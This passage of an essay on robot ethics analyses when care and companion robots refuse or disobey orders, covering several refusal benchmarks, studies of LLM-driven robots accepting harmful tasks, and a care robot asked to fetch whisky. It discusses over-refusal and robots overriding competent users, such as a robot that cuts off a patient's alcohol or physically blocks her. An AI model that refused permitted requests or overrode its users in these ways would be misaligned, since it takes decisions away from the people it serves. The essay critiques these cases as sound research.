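- Goal priority and timing: He wants the floor swept while the robot is helping his mother out of the bath.
- Social role and obligation: A stranger at the door tells the robot to come with him.
- Normative permissibility: The user asks for forty pounds out of his mother's handbag.

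In a later paper, Briggs and colleagues imagine robots that misjudge their duties. A care-home resident says she needs help in her room, and the robot follows her although it is supposed to stay in the common area. Whether that is a mistake surely depends on what kind of help she needs. In another example, a contractor laying a floor asks for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The request was acceptable, so the robot needs to check its plan for carrying out an order as well as the order itself.

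Briggs and Scheutz built a simple version of the conditions into DIARC, the robot architecture that Jackson and Williams later changed so that it checks a command before asking for details. The central rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants done. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do it (obl) and no permission to leave it undone (per). A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but some goals need an administrator. If an action might harm anyone, including the robot itself, the robot has permission not to do it. Unlike Asimov's robots, it may therefore refuse an order that would damage only itself.

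In their demonstration, a NAO robot stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses and explains why. When the person repeats the order, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. With only the person's word to rely on, the robot accepts this as an exception to its safety rule and walks forward when told to again.

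The order in which the software checks the conditions also affects what the robot says. The software checks knowledge first, and if that check fails, the robot replies that it doesn't know how to do the task. A robot asked to break into a neighbour's computer might therefore say that it doesn't know how, without mentioning that breaking in is wrong.

People seem to dislike that kind of answer. In the experiment about the cup and the sleeping woman, Hanson and colleagues asked 97 people to choose the best refusal for each of three requests. Of their 291 choices, 258 included the moral reason, and 13 gave the robot's inability as the sole reason. Participants split almost evenly over whether to mention inability as well as the moral reason. Some thought mentioning it would discourage the person from asking again, while one objected that whether the robot throws liquid on people should not depend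 on its ability to throw. The experiment was about inability, not ignorance, but the same preference probably applies to both.

### When guessing beats obeying

An order is evidence of what a person wants, but people sometimes give orders that don't match their preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows the literal order with one that estimates the person's preferences from past orders and does whatever best satisfies them.

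They assume that the person usually asks for the better option but sometimes slips:

P(the person orders a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / β)

Q(a) is how much option a is really worth to the person, and β measures how erratic their orders are. When β is close to zero they always order the best option, and when it is very large they order at random. Milli and colleagues then define the robot's "autonomy advantage", Δ, as the average extra value the person gets because the robot uses its own judgment:

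Δ = average of (value of what the robot does − value of what the person ordered)

Suppose a woman's evening tea is worth 4 to her if it is decaffeinated and 2 if it is not, and β is 2. She will ask for decaffeinated tea on about 73 per cent of evenings and for ordinary tea, by mistake, on the rest. The tea an obedient robot brings is worth 3.46 to her on average. A robot that has learned her preferences brings decaffeinated tea every evening, which is worth 4, so Δ is 0.54.

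The researchers prove that, if its model is right, the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does equally well only if the person always orders the best option, in which case it obeys. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. Erratic people have the most to gain in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

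The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the woman prefers ordinary tea when her sister visits, but the robot's model doesn't account for visitors. On those evenings ordinary tea is worth 4 and decaffeinated tea 2. The obedient robot still averages 3.46, because she usually asks for what she wants, but the clever one confidently brings her decaffeinated tea, so Δ is now −1.46.

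In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features still did better than obedient ones, and they obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to check its model of what the user wants. For example, it could obey its first ten orders and check whether any preferences it can represent would make each order sensible. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In general, they advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

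That advice works for the tea but not for the handbag, because Milli and colleagues assume that the robot and the person share the same goal. In their model, the robot always obeys a perfectly rational person, even one who is stealing. The son really wants the forty pounds, so the better the robot understands him, the more reliably it will fetch the money. His mother's loss counts only if he cares about it.

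The warning sign can also mislead the robot when someone else is at risk. If a man orders his robot to crush extra sleeping pills into his mother's tea, and the robot can't think of any preference that would explain the order, obeying is the worst thing it could do.

### Seven possible replies

A robot that is to protect other people needs some measure of harm that doesn't depend on what its user wants. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, include one in their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training and testing software robots. A simulated user gives one command after another, and the robot answers each with one of seven actions:

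1. Comply.
2. Refuse without giving a reason.
3. Refuse with a neutral explanation.
4. Refuse with an empathic explanation.
5. Refuse constructively ("no, but...").
6. Ask for clarification, which makes the risk less uncertain.
7. Propose an alternative ("let's instead...").

The robot receives an estimate of the command's risk, from 0 to 1, with some random error. The simulation tracks how much the user trusts the robot, how pleasant the user's mood is (valence) and how worked up the user is (arousal). Users come in several types, such as cautious, risk-seeking and impatient. The level above which risk counts as too high, called the refusal threshold, shifts with trust and mood.

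The robot learns by trial and error. It receives a reward after each action and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The reward goes up when the task progresses, when the robot explains itself or proposes an alternative, and when it refuses a really risky command. It goes down when somebody is harmed, and by smaller amounts whenever the robot refuses or asks for clarification. The published formula also subtracts blame, but Kuzmenko and Shvai did not use their survey's blame estimates in training.

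Trust has its own penalty:

H = max(0, 0.6 − trust, trust − 0.8)

The penalty is zero while trust stays between 0.6 and 0.8, and it grows if the user trusts the robot too little or too much.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a user asks the robot to carry a pan of boiling soup to the table while his small niece is playing on the floor. The robot estimates the risk at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. It could carry the pan, or it could refuse constructively by offering to bring the soup once she has moved.

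The weights here are invented. The robot earns 1 point for finishing the task and loses 5 for an accident. If the robot carried the pan, trust would fall to 0.45, which is 0.15 below the acceptable range, and the robot would lose 2 points per unit of that gap.

| | Carry the pan | Offer to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the task | +1.0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of an accident (5 × 0.6) | −3.0 | 0 |
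| Trust penalty (2 × 0.15) | −0.3 | 0 |
| Cost of refusing | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bonus for explanation and style | 0 | +0.3 |
| Bonus for refusing a risky command | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | −2.3 | +0.5 |

The robot should offer to wait. Now suppose the niece is in the next room and the risk is only 0.3, below the threshold. Carrying the pan scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even if trust stays within the range. Offering to wait no longer earns the bonus for refusing a risky command, so it scores 0. The robot still refuses, although by the benchmark's standard it should have carried the pan. If a designer sets a high enough penalty for accidents, the robot will refuse too often, whatever the threshold is.

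### A puzzle about the threshold

Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises the threshold and so favours refusal. But if a robot refuses when the risk exceeds the threshold, a higher threshold should make it refuse less often. In the soup example, the risk is 0.6, so refusal is justified at a threshold of 0.5. If a loss of trust raised the threshold to 0.7, refusal would no longer be justified.

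This may be a slip in the wording, or the code may use the threshold differently. On their project page, Kuzmenko and Shvai write only that trust and mood shape the threshold, and in February 2026 the page had no working link to the code. This unresolved question affects the results because the researchers compare the true risk with the threshold to decide which refusals were justified.

Even with the direction corrected, it is odd to let the user's trust in the robot decide whether a refusal is justified, because that trust doesn't affect how badly the soup would burn his niece. How much he trusts the robot may be a good reason to change how it explains itself.

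### Safer, and more often wrong to refuse

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared a learned policy with several simple rules over 100 simulated episodes. An outcome counted as unsafe if the robot obeyed a risky command and harm followed.

| Policy | Unsafe outcomes, as a share of risky commands | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals that were justified | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | none made | 0.16 |
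| Refuse according to a fixed risk rule | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

The robot that always complied did harm in only 70.2 per cent of risky cases, because by chance some risky commands caused no harm. If chance prevented harm equally often under the fixed rule, the robot following that rule still obeyed about 37 per cent of risky commands. The robot using the learned policy obeyed less than 1 per cent.

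The learned policy also refused most often, and more often without justification. The figures imply about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with about one under the fixed rule. The two policies tied at 0.75 on F1, a score that combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of commands deserving refusal that the robot refused. So the learned policy was much safer, but not clearly better at telling which commands deserved refusal.

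Part of the robot's safety probably came from being able to ask for clarification or propose alternatives, as well as comply or refuse. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested this by training a robot without those two extra actions. Unsafe outcomes rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46. (The 1.7 per cent comes from a separate comparison, so it differs from the standard learner's 0.5 per cent in the table.) A companion robot may avoid a lot of trouble by asking what its user is trying to achieve, as long as it first checks that the request isn't simply wrong.

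The robots did worse with unfamiliar types of user and with disturbances such as less accurate risk estimates. The standard learner's unsafe outcomes rose to 9.9 per cent and its refusals to 27.9 per episode, while average trust fell to 0.46. A version with action masking, which blocks certain actions outright, had the fewest unsafe outcomes, at 8.3 per cent, but refused 31.2 times per episode. Even under familiar conditions, its rate of unsafe outcomes was 1.3 per cent, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance".

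The near-perfect trust in the learned policy is hard to believe. A real person whose robot needlessly refused four requests in one session might well switch it off. Kuzmenko and Shvai call the simulated trust a proxy, and they calibrated it with a small survey that included no needless refusals.

### What 54 people thought of the refusals

The survey presented ten short written scenarios set in places such as hospitals, laboratories, warehouses and offices. In each one, somebody gave a robot a clearly risky order. The robot obeyed, refused and expressed concern that people could get hurt, or refused and proposed something safer. Each of the 54 participants read all ten scenarios, and the robot's response in each scenario was chosen at random.

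On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it gave an empathic refusal and 6.20 when it gave a constructive one. Participants rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

People in this survey clearly trusted a robot more when it refused a dangerous order, which goes against the idea that a robot must obey to be accepted. The gap of 0.09 between the two kinds of refusal is too small to guide a designer. No robot gave a plain refusal, so the survey can't show that expressing concern or offering an alternative adds anything to one. *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) also suggests that constructive additions "may" make a refusing robot seem more trustworthy, a hedge that appears in the paper's full title.

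The participants were 22 years old on average and mostly lived in Ukraine. They read about strangers in workplaces and were never refused anything themselves. An 80-year-old whose own robot won't bring her a stepladder might view the refusal less favorably.

Every order was clearly risky, so the survey also didn't measure over-refusal. A robot that refused everything would have scored very well. To measure the drawbacks of needless refusals, researchers would have to include some harmless requests, such as fetching a blanket, and have the robot refuse those too.

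The benchmark's target for trust also came from the survey, and it is rather arbitrary. Kuzmenko and Shvai converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the average, about 0.7, as the ideal level. That average depends on how many of the robots in the stories behaved badly. If half of them had obeyed, instead of about a third, the ideal would have been about 0.58. Participants' trust in the two kinds of refusal was about 0.85 and 0.87. The reward formula treats anything above 0.8 as too much, so it would penalise a robot for earning as much trust as participants gave the robots that refused well.

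The benchmark can help engineers compare ways of training a robot to avoid accidents. But a robot trained only to avoid accidents would probably fetch the forty pounds from the handbag, because lifting banknotes out of a bag is physically very safe.

### Robots run by language models

Many newer robots use a language model to interpret requests and plan actions. The model has learned a lot about theft, privacy and manners from human writing, so nobody needs to list every forbidden action. But it may not apply that knowledge when someone gives it an order.

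Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave several highly rated language models harmful instructions for a robot and asked whether the tasks were acceptable and feasible. The models accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful tasks, including taking away people's mobility aids. That example is especially worrying for a care robot, because a user whose walking frame has been taken may be unable to follow the robot to get it back.

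All the models failed, but the standard was strict. A model failed if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or one impossible task as feasible. Azeem and colleagues compare this to test-flying an aircraft, which engineers should treat as unsafe until they fix any critical part that fails in a few early tests. This standard makes sense for deciding whether to sell a robot, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would do something terrible. Newer models may also do better.

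The researchers also found that models rated people by their labels. GPT-3.5, for example, gave low ratings for trustworthiness as a collaborator to people described only as blind, mute or paralysed. A robot that has to decide whose orders to follow, or whose excuse to believe, could therefore treat a disabled user's good reason as suspect.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark better measures how often a model's judgment agrees with people's. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) started with pictures from robots in homes and offices and used an image generator to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table. They also turned American hospital injury reports into everyday situations. Given an instruction and its context, the model has to label the instruction as undesirable or not. The right label depends heavily on context,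 since "grasp the chainsaw" may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

In the best result, the model agreed with human judgments 84.3 per cent of the time. That figure counts agreeing to something dangerous and refusing unnecessarily as equally bad, so it doesn't show which mistake the model made more often. The test also measures only judgments about instructions, while a companion robot has to act on its judgment and tell its user why.

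The model got this score using a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that it reads before each question. Other models had written the rules based on what could go wrong in the pictures. The researchers improved some constitutions by having a model repeatedly look for a situation where a rule gave a bad result and amend the rule. In one case this raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

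One of these constitutions includes rules to communicate "respectfully and politely", to follow instructions carefully, and to "respect the privacy and property of others". The last rule covers the handbag without mentioning handbags, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. The constitution also requires the robot to put other people's safety and wellbeing before its own goals, but it doesn't rank instructions against property, so the language model has to work out which comes first.

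Sermanet and colleagues want people to review the rules and adapt them to each place, since a factory and a hospital need different ones. In a shared home, people would also have to decide who may edit the rules. If the son can edit them, he can delete the rule about property before he asks for the money.

Google has also tested its own robot models on ASIMOV. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the company's robot reasoning model and its general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash performed similarly, and that both did well on questions about physical dangers. Google had trained the robot model further on questions of this kind, so that model's result is weaker evidence of how it would handle something new.

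*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presented a second version of the benchmark, part of which tests whether models understand how likely and how serious an injury would be. Google's safety measures for that robot model also include physical safeguards, such as collision avoidance, and rules for conversation that cover hate speech, sexual content and the disclosure of personal information. These precautions are sensible, but only a check on the meaning of the action could catch the request for forty pounds, because the request contains no offensive words and fetching the money involves no collision.

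*RobotValues*, a household benchmark from 2026, comes closer to this problem by testing what models do when human values conflict. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating people, and they too rarely chose actions that protected privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against these tendencies, the models chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time. For example, a robot might open a mother's handbag to oblige her son, even after she had told it to put her privacy first.

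## The care robot asked for something that harms only the user

A robot that refuses to take money from a handbag is protecting the money's owner, but that reason doesn't apply when the person mainly at risk is the one giving the order. Imagine Joan, who is 78, lives alone and has drunk heavily for years. She broke her hip in the spring, and a care robot (a companion robot that also does nursing and household tasks) now fetches whatever she can't reach. One evening, after three whiskies, she asks it for a fourth. The robot mentions that her doctor has advised her to cut down. She tells it to get the drink anyway and not to tell her daughter.

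Millar (2016) describes a similar case in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic with a broken pelvis and arm, leaves hospital early because a rented robot can look after her at home. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon it calculates that she has drunk more than its safety settings allow and tells her it has "cut her off".

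### Five things the robot could do

| Response | Joan's health | Her freedom | Her privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the whisky | Another fall is more likely | She decides | Nobody else finds out | She can rely on the robot, but her daughter may come to resent it |
| Fetch it with a warning | The same, unless she changes her mind | She decides, knowing the risk | Nobody else finds out | Little harm if the robot says it once |
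| Delay, for example by offering supper first | She may drink less | Slightly reduced | Nobody else finds out | Depends on whether the robot is honest about the delay |
| Refuse | Safer tonight, unless she goes into withdrawal | Greatly reduced, because she can't get the bottle herself | Nobody else finds out | She may stop asking it for help with other things |
| Tell her daughter | Help may come, or Joan may hide her drinking better | Her family may put pressure on her | Lost | Hard to repair |

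Refusing can be dangerous, even though it looks cautious. Millar lists withdrawal among the harms that Mia's robot might cause. People who are physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures and occasionally die if they stop drinking suddenly, so a robot that abruptly cut off a heavy drinker could put her back in hospital.

Delay is milder, and a craving may pass while Joan eats. But the robot should tell her that it is delaying. If it pretended to search for the bottle, it would be deciding for her while letting her think she had decided.

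### The argument from autonomy

Joan is an adult in her own home. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) argues that older people who are frail but mentally capable should have the same freedom as anyone in middle age, including the freedom to make mistakes and take the consequences. A forty-year-old who is on crutches or forgets appointments still makes his own decisions.

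Sorell and Draper want care robots to promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy normally comes first. Safety outweighs it only if the likely harm is serious, and they set a high threshold for serious harm. For example, if a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she should be able to turn off the robot's reminders to use it.

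Overruling a competent adult for her own good is paternalism. Millar describes how engineers can build it into a machine without meaning to. He calls a robot a moral proxy when it makes a hard moral decision on its user's behalf. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors commonly made such decisions for their patients, but medicine has since rejected the practice as unethical. Millar sees little reason to let designers bring it back through a robot's settings. His argument is especially strong in Joan's case, since she is awake and can say what she wants.

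However, a right to drink does not obviously include a right to have drinks brought to you. Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy, which is choosing for oneself, from independence, which is being able to act on that choice without anyone else's help or consent. A human carer could accept that drinking is Joan's own choice and still decline to pour her drinks.

But a human carer who declines may be following her own conscience. A robot has no conscience to protect, so its refusal has to serve somebody's purpose, such as keeping Joan well or protecting its manufacturer from lawsuits. Millar suspects that a company would limit Mia's alcohol mainly because of liability. That may be a reasonable purpose, but if Millar is right, a robot that tells Mia the limit is "in the interest of her safety" gives her only part of the reason.

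### The argument from care

Protecting Joan's future freedom is some reason to refuse her a fourth whisky, but the same argument would justify too many restrictions. The drink could lead to another broken hip, which could force her to leave the home where she makes her own choices. Someone who cared about her freedom over the next five years might therefore restrict it tonight. But almost anything an older person does could end in a fall, so a robot that followed this argument consistently would keep her in her chair.

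A better argument is that the robot changes how much Joan drinks. Before her accident, she had to get up for every glass, and eventually she was too tired or too drunk to bother. The robot doesn't get tired, so it removes a limit that used to protect her.

Millar suggests a way to restore that limit. Mia would decide, with or without expert advice, how much alcohol the robot may bring her. Before bringing more, the robot could ask her to do a task as demanding as fetching the drink herself would normally be, and refuse if she failed. The idea is ingenious, but a suitable task would be hard to design. It can't involve walking, because of her injury. If it tested for steady hands, a sober woman with a tremor might fail, while an experienced drinker might pass after drinking a dangerous amount. The test also wouldn't detect any sleeping tablets she had taken.

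He is less convincing when he plays down the danger of another injury by arguing that Mia could hurt herself while drunk with or without a robot. She can barely move, so unless somebody else would bring her alcohol, she can get drunk at home only because the robot fetches it.

Sorell and Draper leave the question of drink open, placing excessive eating, drinking and smoking somewhere between a user refusing to cooperate in staying mobile and a robot obeying every order, even a suicidal one. Their distinction between minor and serious harm suggests what the robot should do for Joan. On an ordinary evening, one more whisky will probably do her no serious harm, so the robot should mention the risk once and bring the glass. If she has taken sleeping tablets or can hardly stay awake, another glass could kill her, so the robot should refuse, and call for medical help if she seems to be in danger.

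The remaining harm builds up over years, and no single glass makes much difference to it, so a rule about tonight's whisky can't deal with it. Joan might be able to deal with it by making a rule for herself.

### Competence and addiction

So far Joan has been competent to decide. Sorell and Draper discuss a user who orders a robot to drop him from a high balcony. They say the robot should refuse even if he has thought it through, because it normally couldn't tell whether he was competent. This uncertainty matters less when the request is for one whisky, because the robot can usually correct a mistake the next day.

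Torras points out in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that a user's state of mind is hard to evaluate and changes over time. Joan may be competent at breakfast but not after her sixth glass of whisky. Slurred speech, or asking the same question three times, would be some evidence that she is no longer competent. The request itself should not count as evidence, because if wanting too much whisky proved that Joan was incompetent, nobody could ever competently choose to drink too much.

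Addiction is more complicated because Joan may want the whisky and also wish that she didn't. The robot can't tell at nine in the evening which wish matters more to her, but it can ask her in the morning. Torras gives the example of a man on a diet who sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals. Joan could similarly tell hers to stop at three glasses. If it then declined to bring a fourth, it would be following her decision rather than the manufacturer's.

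She would also need to be able to change her mind. If changes to the limit took effect the next morning, she could drop it, but not in the middle of a craving. If she is physically dependent, cutting down gradually under a plan made with her doctor would be safer than stopping suddenly.

Torras describes three ways to design this kind of influence. With an opt-in design, users choose the setting themselves, as Joan does here. With an opt-out design, the robot arrives with a default limit that users can change. She calls the third design "no way out" because the user cannot get past the limit. Mia's robot appears to use this third design, which is the hardest to justify for a competent adult.

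### Doctor's orders and who owns the robot

A doctor's advice gives Joan a good reason to drink less, but it doesn't bind her in her own home. As Millar notes, a home-care nurse recommends how a patient should behave but doesn't manage her drinking. A robot could have more authority if Joan had agreed to a treatment that included a limit on alcohol. A patient in intensive care who has consented to a course of treatment doesn't have to approve every drug the nurse gives her, and a robot enforcing an agreed limit would be acting much like that nurse. The agreement has to be voluntary, though. If Joan's only alternative was a care home, she may have signed because she was afraid of losing her house.

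Who owns the robot should matter less than people tend to think. A hospital that lends Joan a wheelchair can ask for it back, but it can't decide whether she goes to the pub in it. If the hospital or her daughter owns the robot, they can set conditions for lending it, as long as they tell Joan before she accepts. Paying for the robot gives them no further authority over her drinking.

### "Don't tell my daughter"

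Joan's request for silence is easier to grant than her request for whisky. She wants to keep her own health private, whereas the son who was after the handbag wanted to hide a wrong from its victim. Sorell and Draper think a care robot should not normally report anything about its user to outsiders without permission. They compare it in this respect to a servant, who keeps household matters private.

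Joan's daughter may feel she has a right to know about the drinking, especially if she is the one who comes round after every fall. Sorell and Draper take the interests of carers seriously, but they generally put the burden of proof on the carer who wants the information. Worry alone is probably not enough to meet it. If Joan looked after her grandson in the evenings, her daughter would have a much stronger claim, because the drinking could harm him as well.

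The robot can keep the secret without lying. If the daughter asks, it can say, "You'd have to ask her about that." It should give the same answer on days when Joan has drunk nothing, or her daughter will soon work out what it means.

However, the robot shouldn't promise complete silence. Sorell and Draper accept that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. An honest answer to Joan would be, "I won't tell her about the whisky, but if you fall and can't get up, I'll call for help." Joan should hear about that exception when the robot arrives, before any fall.

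### What older people and carers say

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) report on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, unpaid carers such as relatives, and professional carers. They discussed four stories in which an older person disagreed with others about how to use a robot.

None of the stories was about alcohol. The closest is about Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and plays poker online through his robot. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker site.

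Participants mostly wanted people to settle such disputes by compromise, persuasion or negotiation, and they tended to let the older person have the final say, though professional carers were the least willing to do so. Participants broadly accepted reminders to take prescribed medicine, but using a robot to prevent drinking or smoking was more controversial. They thought a robot should try to persuade the user only for a limited time, and some feared what would happen if it refused to help someone who depended on it. In one story, a robot encourages a woman with leg ulcers to walk to the kitchen for her drinks. Participants worried that she would become dehydrated if neither she nor the robot gave in.

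They were much firmer about falls. The predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should call for help whatever the person wanted, although many would first give him time to get up. They had few objections to health professionals seeing the robot's records but were uneasy about relatives seeing them, a distinction that matters for Joan's secret.

Draper and Sorell are stricter than their participants about sharing the robot's data with professionals. Patients without a robot can mislead their doctors about how much they drink, and Draper and Sorell think people who need a robot should keep that freedom. They would let doctors check a patient's account against the robot's data only with the patient's consent. That seems right, though the robot could still remind Joan to mention the whisky when her doctor prescribes something new.

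The study gives a good idea of people's reasons, but not of how common each view is. Draper and Sorell also wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between the six values they had already proposed, which they acknowledge almost certainly biased the results.

### A poll about an alcoholic's drink

*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, that drew 325 responses. The poll presented two cases. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack is a severely obese 42-year-old man who asks for junk food after a stroke.

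In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey switched to "never" when it belonged to someone else.

When the initiative asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. This is consistent with the drop, since the half who thought ownership mattered could account for all of it by changing their answers.

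One respondent suggested that the robot should "reject once, twice, whatever" and then obey. This rule has the same weakness as the tower robot, which gives in when orders are repeated. Another respondent thought the patient and the doctor should program the robot together, which is close to one of the arrangements Millar finds acceptable for Mia.

The initiative didn't tell poll respondents whether Emma was competent. It noticed a similar gap in another of its polls, reported on Robohub, where it asked how much seniors should interact with care robots but didn't mention the seniors' cognitive abilities.

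Surveys about robots also tend to miss the people who would use them. Menon, Carta and colleagues, in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, give the request for an alcoholic drink as an example of a conflict between obeying and preventing harm. They point to a recent survey on the acceptance of social robots in which only 5 per cent of respondents were over 55. Their own pilot workshop, where teams debated how a robot should rank such principles, had fewer than 20 participants, with an average age of 37. (They have since designed an online version for people who can't or won't attend in person.)

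### How much a preference can settle

Millar doubts that even a perfect survey would settle what a robot should do. He discusses a self-driving car that must either hit a child or kill its passenger by swerving. If 99 per cent of users preferred to sacrifice the child, he argues, designers would still have no moral authority to program every car that way. Another Robohub article, about health privacy, takes nearly the opposite view, that asking the various stakeholders is the best way to choose a care robot's rules.

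Asking people is a sensible way to choose default settings, since a robot has to do something before Joan adjusts it. Designers can also learn which behaviour users would find intolerable, such as standing by after a fall. But asking people can't settle whether Joan may have her whisky. The drink affects her body, so her answer counts for far more than the average answer of 325 strangers. Her answer may also change once she has lived with the robot for a month, which is a good reason to ask her again.

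### Refusing to fetch and physically preventing

Suppose the robot refuses, and Joan takes her stick and sets off for the cupboard. The robot could let her go, or it could block the doorway, take the glass from her hand or pour the whisky down the sink.

Stopping her needs a much stronger justification than refusing to help. If the robot refuses, she can still do whatever she could have done without it, but blocking the door prevents her from doing something she could have done by herself. The robot might also knock her over and cause the injury it is trying to prevent. Torras argues that robots should not touch people or impose behaviour on them without first informing and consulting them.

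Force can still be right in an emergency. Torras cites two other researchers, Sharkey and Sharkey, who ask whether a robot should stop a child who is about to run into heavy traffic, if it can. Most people would say it should, because the child doesn't understand the danger, the harm is immediate and the robot has to hold her only for a moment. A competent adult on her way to a fourth whisky differs in all three respects. If Joan were so drunk that she mistook the top of the stairs for the bathroom door, the robot could reasonably stand in her way.

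The more dependent a user is, the closer refusing to help comes to preventing them from acting. Some of Draper and Sorell's participants thought it acceptable for Louis's family to replace his sticks with a walking frame, since he could still get about, and to block poker on the robot, since he could gamble in other ways. By the same reasoning, the robot's refusal to fetch whisky is fairly mild while Joan can reach the cupboard herself. But refusing would have been as effective as locking the cupboard during the weeks when she couldn't stand and nobody else was there to pour.

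## Insults and sexual demands aimed at the robot itself

Suppose the robot refuses Joan a whisky one evening and she calls it a stupid bitch. She isn't asking it to do anything, nobody else is in the house, and the robot probably can't be hurt. It could apologise for upsetting her, as a patient waiter might, or play along, roughly as some voice assistants used to do.

### From blushing to "I won't respond to that"

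If a user called Siri, Apple's voice assistant, a bitch, it used to reply, "I'd blush if I could." UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used the reply as the title of a report on the gender gap in digital skills, EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019). The report calls Siri's manner obsequious and describes the same servility in many other assistants that sound like young women. According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, the study found that assistants almost never called a user's words inappropriate, however cruel. When a user said "You're pretty," Google Assistant thanked them and joked about its plastic.

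Designers can't treat such remarks as rare. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* gives a conservative estimate that 5 per cent of exchanges with assistants are sexually explicit.

Apple dropped the reply about blushing after the news site Quartz investigated such replies in 2017. By April 2019, Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that." In November 2020, one of its two replies to "you're stupid" was "I won't respond to that." The comparison is rough because the insults differ, but the 2020 reply is a refusal, while the 2019 reply sounds like a failure to understand.

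In its report, UNESCO asked for a flat reply at the least. It also recommended programming assistants to discourage sexist insults, but doubted that companies would do so until someone showed that users wouldn't mind.

### Arguing, attacking or letting it pass

In Uppsala University's *Social robots can help breaking norms* (2024), the roboticist Katie Winkle describes everyday assistants as submissive women who answer just as politely when the user shouts. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Winkle, Melsión and colleagues tested whether people would mind a robot that answered back.

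They showed videos to 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15. In each, Sara, a talking robot head with a woman's face and voice, invites a young man and a young woman to study robotics. Sara says she would especially like to work with girls, because the future is "too important to be left to men". In the version for pupils aged 13 and over, the man tells her to shut up, calls her an idiot and says girls should be in the kitchen. In the version for younger pupils, he only calls her and her speech stupid.

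Each pupil saw one of three replies. The table gives the wording for the older pupils. The interest scores run from 0 to 4.

| Sara's reply | Girls' ratings of her credibility | Significant changes in interest in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: "I won't respond to that." | Lowest | Boys fell from 2.68 to 2.35 |
| Arguing: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots." | Highest | Boys fell from 2.56 to 2.20 |
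| Attacking: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!" | In between | Girls fell from 2.42 to 2.00 |

The girls' ratings followed the same order for expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, which together make up credibility here. The boys' ratings didn't depend on the reply. So arguing back made Sara more credible to girls without making her less credible to boys.

Sara was there to recruit girls, but those who heard her insult the man became less interested in learning about robotics. Winkle and colleagues suggest that some of the girls, unsure of their own technical ability, imagined the robot calling them idiots too. This is a guess, but such a fear would be a serious problem for a companion robot, because its user has to keep living with it after hearing it insult someone else.

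Their most hopeful finding is that boys who heard the argument became less inclined to think that girls find computer science harder. The change was small, from 1.66 to 1.41 on the same scale (p = 0.023). Boys and girls in three conditions answered four such questions before and after the video. That makes 24 comparisons, and about one would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. There is much stronger evidence that girls' interest dropped after the attack (p < 0.001).

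### The same insult in three countries

Winkle, Jackson and colleagues addressed some of these doubts in a follow-up with adults, *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*. They showed the older pupils' version to 66 people in the United States, 77 in Japan and 82 in Sweden, mostly students and university staff.

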